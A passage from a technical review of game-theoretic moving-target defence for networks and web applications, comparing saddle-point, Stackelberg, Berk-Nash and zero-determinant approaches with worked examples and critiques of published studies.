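| Python, PostgreSQL | 16.6 | 1.0 |

The best policy is to move to Python and PostgreSQL and stay there. Further switching helps little, even against an attacker who always picks the most harmful attack. Against that attacker, staying put gives an expected loss of 32.5 per round. The best random mixture of configurations lowers this only to about 31.4, and it requires frequent switches, each carrying a penalty of 50. The experiment therefore tests how quickly a defender finds a safe configuration, not whether switching makes the system harder to attack. Zhu and Başar's original simulation is similar in this respect.

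A second environment had two network nodes that the defender could take offline. While an unknown attacker targeted one of them, the new method kept that node offline as much as possible, and it earned 18% more than FPL-MTD. Bose and colleagues also prove that policy regret can grow linearly for any defence strategy, and they leave tests on real systems to future work. They published a later version at the COMSNETS conference as *Adaptive moving target defense in web applications and networks using factored MDP* (2025).

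### Learning with a wrong model

All of these methods can fail if the defender misunderstands the attack. In 2017, many organisations mistook the destructive malware NotPetya for ransomware and responded accordingly, which delayed effective measures. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to motivate a method that does not require either player's set of possible models to include the true one. Moving-target defence can also leave an attacker with a wrong model, if the attacker maps a network without realising that the map will go out of date.

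In their zero-sum game, the attacker tries to compromise servers, and the defender decides when to interrupt the service and recover them. The defender sees only alerts from an intrusion detector, while the attacker sees everything, including which servers it controls.

Each player keeps a probability distribution over possible models, such as different success rates for an attack. The defender also keeps a distribution over how far ahead the attacker plans. In every round, a player draws a model from its distribution and uses it to predict the opponent's strategy. The player plans a few steps ahead as if the model were true, assuming it will follow a simple base strategy after that. Then it acts, observes the result, and updates its distribution by Bayes' rule.

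Hammar and colleagues prove that if the true parameters stop changing, each player's beliefs concentrate on the models that fit best. The measure of fit is the relative entropy between the observations that actually occur and those that the model predicts. The theorem does not guarantee that the strategies settle. If they do, they reach a variant of a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, which has three properties:

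- Each player's strategy is the best one according to its own beliefs and planning horizon.
- Those beliefs include only the models that best fit the observations produced by the players' own behaviour.
- The long-run distribution of the defender's beliefs about the state of the system no longer changes.

In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, neither player believes it could gain by deviating, but either may be mistaken, whereas at a saddle point neither could gain by deviating in the true game.

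A simplified version of the worked example shows the difference. The attacker can target $v_1$, which only $c_1$ exposes, or $v_3$, which only $c_2$ exposes. The true average damages are 3 and 2, with random noise in each round. The attacker knows this, but the defender is convinced that $v_3$ does average damage of either 3 or 4. The best fit within the defender's set is 3, however long it observes. The following odds are then a steady state:

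| | Saddle point | Berk-Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's probability of $c_1$ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Attacker's probability of $v_1$ | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| True risk of $c_1$ | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| True risk of $c_2$ | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Risk of $c_2$ according to the defender | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The defender believes that both configurations have a risk of 1.5, so it sees no reason to change its odds. In fact, moving to $c_2$ would lower its expected loss from 1.2 to 1.0, at least until the attacker responded. More observations don't help, because the defender ruled out the true value from the start.

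The two kinds of steady state coincide if the best-fitting models predict the observations exactly and both players plan infinitely far ahead. The Berk-Nash equilibrium is then also a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best response from every point in the game, given beliefs that follow from the observations. In a zero-sum game, such a pair of strategies is a saddle point.

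The planning step provides only a weak guarantee in practice. Under the player's own model, planning never gives a worse result than the base strategy. But the resulting strategy's distance from the best response is only guaranteed to be at most $2\gamma^{\ell}/(1-\gamma)$ times the base strategy's distance, where $\ell$ is the number of steps planned and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is 198 for one step of planning and doesn't fall below 1 until 528 steps. The computation needed for exact planning grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the paper's timing tests stop at four.

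In simulations where the defender considered only two possibilities for how far ahead the attacker was planning, it identified the right one within five rounds. The defender's costs were also much steadier than when each side repeatedly trained a best response to the other, which made them oscillate. With two possibilities, the method converged in 6.7 minutes. Fictitious play took about 4,800 minutes to nearly converge, but the times aren't directly comparable because it was looking for an approximate Nash equilibrium. When the number of clients on the network kept changing, the defender's beliefs did not converge.

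The researchers also ran their method on a *digital twin*, an emulated copy of a network with 64 virtual servers and working attack software. They compared it with two settings of the Snort intrusion prevention system. The new method blocked about as little legitimate traffic as the more lenient setting and about as much attack traffic as the stricter one. It also adjusted when the pattern of alerts changed. This is better evidence than a purely numerical simulation, but the attacker followed a fixed strategy, and the defender's two candidate models included the correct one both before and after the change. The defender also responded by blocking addresses, so the test is not direct evidence about moving configurations.

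### Unknown exploits and the timing of moves

*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) extends these methods with a simulator that includes *zero-day* exploits, which earlier models left out. These exploits use flaws the defender doesn't know about, so they are hard to fit into an ordinary game, which assumes that both players know which actions are possible. In CyGym, both sides know the probability distribution from which exploits come, but only the attacker knows which ones it has. Once the attacker uses an exploit and the defender discovers and analyses it, it joins the list of known attacks.

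The simulator also models detection more realistically than most. Computers on the network run ordinary workloads, and the defender trains an anomaly detector on the resulting traffic. Attacks also create traffic, so a more aggressive attacker is easier to detect. The defender can reset or reconfigure machines, update their software, or cut connections, but each of these can prevent useful work from finishing.

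Lanier and Vorobeychik use a version of double oracle to find approximate equilibria. In a case study based on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign against US infrastructure, both sides' equilibrium strategies tended to outperform simple rules. As in the earlier double-oracle study, each side learned against a fixed mixture of opposing policies, and the contest was simulated.

Sun, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Moving Target Defense Temporal Decision-Making Approach*, study when the defender should move rather than what it should move to. They adapt *FlipIt*, a game in which two players compete for control of a resource that either can seize at any time. In their version, the defender acts first in each round and the attacker then responds. Both learn by "win or learn fast", a rule under which a player adjusts its strategy in small steps when it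 is doing better than its long-run average strategy would, and in large steps when it is doing worse.

The difference in step size is meant to produce stable learning, and the two-server game shows why it can. Let $x$ and $y$ be the deviations of the defender's and the attacker's probabilities of choosing A from one half. If each player shifts its odds in proportion to what it would gain, then

$$\dot x=-2\alpha_D\,y,\qquad \dot y=2\alpha_A\,x ,$$

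where $\alpha_D$ and $\alpha_A$ are their learning rates. With equal, constant rates, play circles the saddle point. The attacker is winning when $x$ and $y$ have the same sign, and the defender is winning when the signs differ, so each player wins for two quarters of every loop. If both use a rate $\alpha_{\text{win}}$ when winning and $\alpha_{\text{lose}}$ when losing, each quarter multiplies the deviation by $\sqrt{\alpha_{\text{win}}/\alpha_{\text{lose}}}$, and a full loop multiplies it by $(\alpha_{\text{win}}/\alpha_{\text{lose}})^2$. With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, deviations shrink to a quarter of their size in each loop.

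Sun and colleagues recommend rates of 0.1 to 0.5 when winning and 0.01 to 0.1 when losing, which contradicts the rule they describe. With rates of 0.2 when winning and 0.1 when losing, deviations in the two-server game would quadruple in each loop. Sun and colleagues report that the defender's rewards converged within 1,000 training games. But their game differs from the two-server game, and rewards can level off while strategies are still changing, so the result is weak evidence that play reached an equilibrium.

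They tested the trained defender on an emulated network of 400 machines that changed their addresses while 50 to 200 hostile machines scanned for them. Without a moving defence, the attackers found nearly every machine within 100 to 300 seconds, but with the trained defender, more than half remained undiscovered. The trained defender changed addresses less often than three existing methods, including Jafarian and colleagues' random host mutation, while protecting the same share of machines.

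The scanning rule probably helped all the moving defences. The hostile machines scanned addresses at random but never scanned the same one twice, so a machine that moved to an already scanned address was safe from then on. An attacker who knew that addresses were changing would scan old ones again. The emulation is closer to a real network than most of the earlier experiments, but its attacker had not adapted to the defence in this respect.

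## Should the defender be modelled as moving first? Stackelberg models since 2016

An attacker who plans to stay for months can study a system before striking. In *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Vadlamudi, Sengupta and colleagues (2016) argue that a model should follow this order, so they treat moving-target defence as a Stackelberg game. The defender first commits to the probabilities of its moves, and the attacker responds knowing them.

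The order of moves makes no difference in a zero-sum game, by the minimax theorem, but it can matter when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. If the defender's next move depends on its last one, the problem also changes when the attacker sees past configurations as well as the defender's probabilities.

### When commitment pays

Suppose the defender in the worked example from the 2013 model has repaired the shared vulnerability $v_2$. Suppose also, as in an earlier variation of the example, that a successful attack on $v_3$ costs the defender 2 but gains the attacker only 1. Each cell gives the defender's loss and then the attacker's gain:

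| | Attack on $v_1$ | Attack on $v_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| $c_2$ | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both sides choose at the same time, each must randomise so that the other is indifferent between its options. The defender uses $c_1$ with probability $p=1/4$, which makes the attacker indifferent because $3p=1-p$, and the attacker targets $v_1$ with probability 0.4. On average, the defender loses 1.2 per round and the attacker gains 0.75.

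If the defender commits to using $c_1$ 26% of the time, an attacker who knows this expects 0.78 from $v_1$ and 0.74 from $v_3$. It therefore always targets $v_1$, and the defender loses only 0.78. As the probability of using $c_1$ falls towards 1/4, the loss approaches 0.75. This small change in the defender's probabilities steers the attacker towards a vulnerability that is usually not exposed.

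Without commitment, this arrangement is unstable. If the attacker always targeted $v_1$, the defender would want to stay in $c_2$, and an attacker who expected that would switch to $v_3$. There is a similar gap in a two-by-two example that Vadlamudi and colleagues use to introduce Stackelberg games, where the leader earns 14/3 with the best commitment and 10/3 in simultaneous play.

The benefit depends on the attacker knowing the odds accurately. An attacker who sees one move an hour would need about 7,700 moves, or more than ten months, to tell 26% from 25% with a margin of two standard errors. A defender could publish its odds or shift them further from 25%. At 30% the loss rises to 0.9, but two weeks of observation are enough to detect the difference.

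Some differences between the defender's loss and the attacker's gain give commitment no value. Suppose that using configuration $i$ adds $k_i$ to the defender's loss but does not affect the attacker's payoff. Adding $k_i to the attacker's gain as well would raise the payoff of every attack equally, so it would not change the attacker's choice. The game therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game with entries $R_{ij}+k_i$, and the order of moves again makes no difference.

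### Several types of attacker

In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the defender doesn't know which type of attacker it faces, but it knows how common each type is and what each type wants. Vadlamudi and colleagues apply this model to a web application with the same four configurations as their 2017 study. Half of their attackers are database specialists, 35% are mainstream hackers who target popular software, 10% are unskilled users of ready-made tools, and 5% work for states.

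With one type of attacker, the defender can compute the best commitment quickly by solving a linear program for each attack. Each program finds the best odds among those that make the attacker prefer that attack, and the defender uses the best result. With several types, each combination of responses needs its own program. The four types in this example have 3, 4, 9 and 5 options, including not attacking, so there are 540 combinations. The problem is NP-hard in general, but a specialised solver took only about a second here.

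The optimal policy uses Python with MySQL 43% of the time, Python with PostgreSQL 41% and PHP with PostgreSQL 16%. It gives the defender an average payoff of 0.91, compared with −0.55 for uniform random choice. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of commitment, because uniform choice is a weak baseline that ignores the payoffs.

The positive reward also depends on the questionable choice to give the defender 5 or 10 points for many failed attacks. In the paper's own results, repairing the MySQL flaw would lower the optimal reward from 0.91 to 0.34, because the repair removes a combined attack on MySQL and PHP that usually earns the defender points. A defender who only wants to limit damage would have no such reason to keep a flaw.

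### An attacker who sees the last configuration

In Vadlamudi and colleagues' model, the defender draws each configuration independently of the last. Feng, Zheng and colleagues objected in *A Stackelberg Game and Markov Modeling of Moving Target Defense* (2017) that two policies can use every configuration equally often and still have very different switching costs. In their model, the defender commits to probabilities for the next configuration that depend on the current one. The attacker knows these probabilities and always learns the previous configuration, which is the worst case for the defender.

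An attack succeeds only if it targets the configuration in use, and every success does damage of 1. The attacker therefore targets the likeliest next configuration. With $S_{ij}$ for the cost of moving from $i$ to $j$ and $\delta$ for the discount factor, the defender's total loss from configuration $i$ onwards satisfies

$$C(i)=\min_p\Big[\max_j p_j+\sum_j p_j\big(S_{ij}+\delta C(j)\big)\Big].$$

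This is a Markov decision process, because the attacker's response is already in the formula as the maximum. The solution has a simple form. Call $\theta_j=S_{ij}+\delta C(j)$ the cost of going to $j$, and rank the possible next configurations from cheapest to dearest. The defender chooses among the cheapest $k$ with equal probability and never uses the rest. Its loss is then

$$\frac{1+\theta_1+\dots+\theta_k}{k},$$

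and it should add the next configuration as long as that configuration's $\theta$ is below the current loss. If the three costs are 0, 0.3 and 0.9, using only the first gives a loss of 1. Adding the second lowers the loss to 0.65, and the third is too expensive to add. The probabilities are equal even though the costs differ, because the attacker always exploits the largest one.

Feng and colleagues also solve the case in which the defender can move from any configuration to $K$ others, each at the same cost $c$. If $c$ is at most 1, the average loss per round is $(1+Kc)/(1+K)$; otherwise the defender should stay where it is. With $c=0.5$, the loss falls from 0.75 with one alternative to 0.625 with three and 0.56 with seven. The total number of configurations doesn't matter, because the attacker knows the previous configuration and only has to guess among that one and the $K$ reachable from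 it.

Commitment has no extra value in Feng and colleagues' model, although they call the game non-zero-sum and criticise earlier stochastic games for ignoring the power of commitment. This is because the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses from attacks, and only the defender's moves determine the switching costs. Their equation is Shapley's equation for a zero-sum game in which the attacker also gains the switching cost, like the earlier example with a cost for every move. They add a fast solution for configurations that are equally valuable and have no vulnerabilities in common.

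### The cloud network again

Chowdhary and colleagues had treated the placement of intrusion detectors as a zero-sum stochastic game and left the general-sum version for later. *General Sum Markov Games for Strategic Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Chowdhary, Huang and colleagues, 2019) presents that version. It drops the zero-sum assumption because attackers do not care how much the detectors slow the service for legitimate users. The researchers measure that slowdown by flooding a simulated network with traffic, with and without the detectors.

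In a single round, this change would make no difference if the slowdown depended only on the defender's choice. Over many rounds it can make a difference, because the attacker influences the next state. A zero-sum attacker, unlike a thief, would value reaching a part of the network where monitoring causes a large slowdown.

The 2019 work uses a Nash equilibrium for an attacker who doesn't know the defender's probabilities and a Stackelberg equilibrium for one who does. The defender often doesn't need to know which case applies. If it can deploy any subset of the detectors it can deploy together, its best commitment is also a Nash strategy. In the two-by-two example above, the defender's probability is likewise 1/4 in simultaneous play and approaches 1/4 under commitment.

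### When to move

All these models have a fixed interval between moves. Li and Zheng (2019), in *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense*, let the defender choose the interval as well as the next configuration. The attacker takes a random time to break each configuration, and the defender's loss is the time the system spends compromised plus the cost of moving. Because the intervals vary, the problem is a *semi-Markov* decision process, in which the defender minimises the average loss per unit of time.

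A simple case shows the trade-off. Take $n$ identical configurations, an exponentially distributed attack time with a mean of 1, and a cost $m$ for each move. If the defender chooses uniformly and moves every $\tau$ units of time, its average loss is

$$\frac{(\tau-1+e^{-\tau})/n+m}{\tau}.$$

With four configurations, the best interval is about 0.8 when the cost is 0.05 and rises to 3 when the cost is 0.2. If the cost stays at 0.05 but attacks take twice as long, the best interval is about 1.1.

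By this formula, a defender should never move once the cost reaches 0.25, and the long-run loss is then 0.25. This result is far too optimistic, because in Li and Zheng's model an attacker who guesses the wrong configuration wastes the whole interval, however long it is. A real attacker would try another exploit, so the model makes long intervals look safer than they are.

In simulations with 5 to 30 configurations, Li and Zheng's method had lower costs than two simpler policies that use one interval for all configurations. The advantage grew with the number of configurations and with the variation in moving costs. Li and Zheng also criticise Zhu and Başar for assuming zero-sum payoffs and a fixed cost of migration. The first criticism is fair, but the 2013 model has no cost per migration, only the entropy penalty on changes in the odds.

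Li, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense*, add several types of attacker whose gains can differ from the defender's losses, so the defender can benefit from commitment. The Bayesian model is a special case in which the intervals between moves are fixed, attacks are instant, and the odds of choosing each next configuration don't depend on the current one. The paper states that using the same odds from every configuration is optimal only if the cost of a move depends on its destination alone, which is too strong. In the earlier two-configuration example, staying was free and moving was not, yet the best odds were the same from both configurations until the cost of moving became too high.

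### Enforcing a relation between the payoffs

A *zero-determinant strategy* lets one player fix a linear relation between the players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. William Press and Freeman Dyson introduced the idea in 2012 for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* applies it to a defender who protects one of $K$ targets in each round.

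The two-by-two example above shows how such a strategy works. Suppose the defender keeps its configuration after a failed attack and tosses a coin after a successful one to decide whether to switch. On average, half of the successful attacks on $v_1$ then move the system from $c_1$ to $c_2$, and half of those on $v_3$ move it back. Since the system must leave $c_1$ as often as it returns, the two kinds of success are equally common in the long run. The defender loses 5 and the attacker gains 4 from one success of each kind, so the defender's loss is always 1.25 times the attacker's gain.

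In general, if $u_d$ and $u_a$ are the two players' payoffs in a round, the defender chooses numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. After each outcome, it sets its next odds so that a weighted sum of the expected changes in its choice equals $\alpha u_d+\beta u_a+\gamma$. The changes average zero over time, so the long-run payoffs satisfy

$$\alpha\bar u_d+\beta\bar u_a+\gamma=0 .$$

Not every relation is possible, because the odds have to stay between 0 and 1.

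A zero-determinant strategy can't outperform the best commitment, because it is one of the strategies the defender could commit to. For some payoffs it matches the best commitment, and in simulations of a network of connected devices it matched or came close to it in every case. It also takes much less computation, which grows like $K^3$ for $K$ targets, compared with a worst-case bound of $2^{K^3}$ for finding the best strategy that depends on the previous round. In another simulation, where the opponent alternated between honest and malicious behaviour, the zero-determinant strategy gave steadier payoffs when the opponent was honest at first and higher ones when it was malicious at first.

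In the two-by-two example, however, the method does badly. After each success the attacker has an even chance of guessing the next configuration, and after a miss it knows where the system is. It therefore succeeds once every 1.5 rounds on average, and the defender loses about 1.67 per round. No other zero-determinant strategy does better in this game, but playing the saddle-point odds limits the loss to 1.2 per round, and the best commitment lowers it to 0.75.

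The paper's program for choosing the best relation would not reveal this. As printed, it finds the defender's best payoff anywhere on the line, without requiring that the attacker would choose that point. In this example it would give a loss of zero. The comparison of computing requirements also leaves out committing to the same odds in every round, which takes little computation. Against one type of attacker, it needs only one linear program per target.

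### The case for the saddle point

The strongest argument against the Stackelberg models is that the saddle point limits the expected damage whatever the attacker wants, which the best commitment does not guarantee. Suppose the attacker in the two-by-two example gains 1.1 from $v_3$ instead of 1. If the defender uses $c_1$ 26% of the time, the attacker will target $v_3$, and this 10% error about the attacker's payoff will nearly double the defender's loss, from 0.78 to 1.48.

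The defender can also choose odds between the two:

| Probability of $c_1$ | Loss if the attacker targets $v_1$ | Largest gain from $v_3$ at which it still does | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.78 | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.29 | 1.40 |
| 0.35 | 1.05 | 1.62 | 1.30 |
| 0.40 (saddle point) | 1.20 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

At 0.35, the defender still does better than at the saddle point if its estimate is right, tolerates an error of about 60%, and risks only 0.1 more in the worst case. For a defender with a rough idea of what attackers want, 0.35 seems a better choice than either extreme.

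Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, reviewed 80 papers, 28 of them on moving-target defence, and found that game models of security largely fail to handle uncertainty about who the attacker is, what it wants and what it can do. As far as they know, security practitioners hardly use such models. One reason they give is that game theorists usually treat an equilibrium as a prediction of how players will end up behaving, whereas a network defender has to compute the equilibrium in advance and deploy it, which requires information the defender rarely has.

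Their criticism that models assume knowledge of the attacker's payoffs applies mainly to general-sum Stackelberg models, because computing a saddle point requires knowing only the defender's losses. Their criticism that models assume a known list of attacks applies to both kinds of model, because an unlisted exploit can undermine saddle-point odds as easily as a Stackelberg commitment. Most of the models also assume a single attacker. Many assume that the defender can see the state of the system, which is a problem for any stochastic game that tracks a hidden intruder.

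According to the review, Stackelberg games follow Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Saddle-point odds also follow this principle.

Bayesian Stackelberg games represent uncertainty about who is attacking, but they require the defender to know how common each type of attacker is. Vadlamudi and colleagues tested how much errors in these frequencies matter. In their web application, the most harmful errors were about mainstream hackers and unskilled users of ready-made tools, who together made up 45% of attackers.
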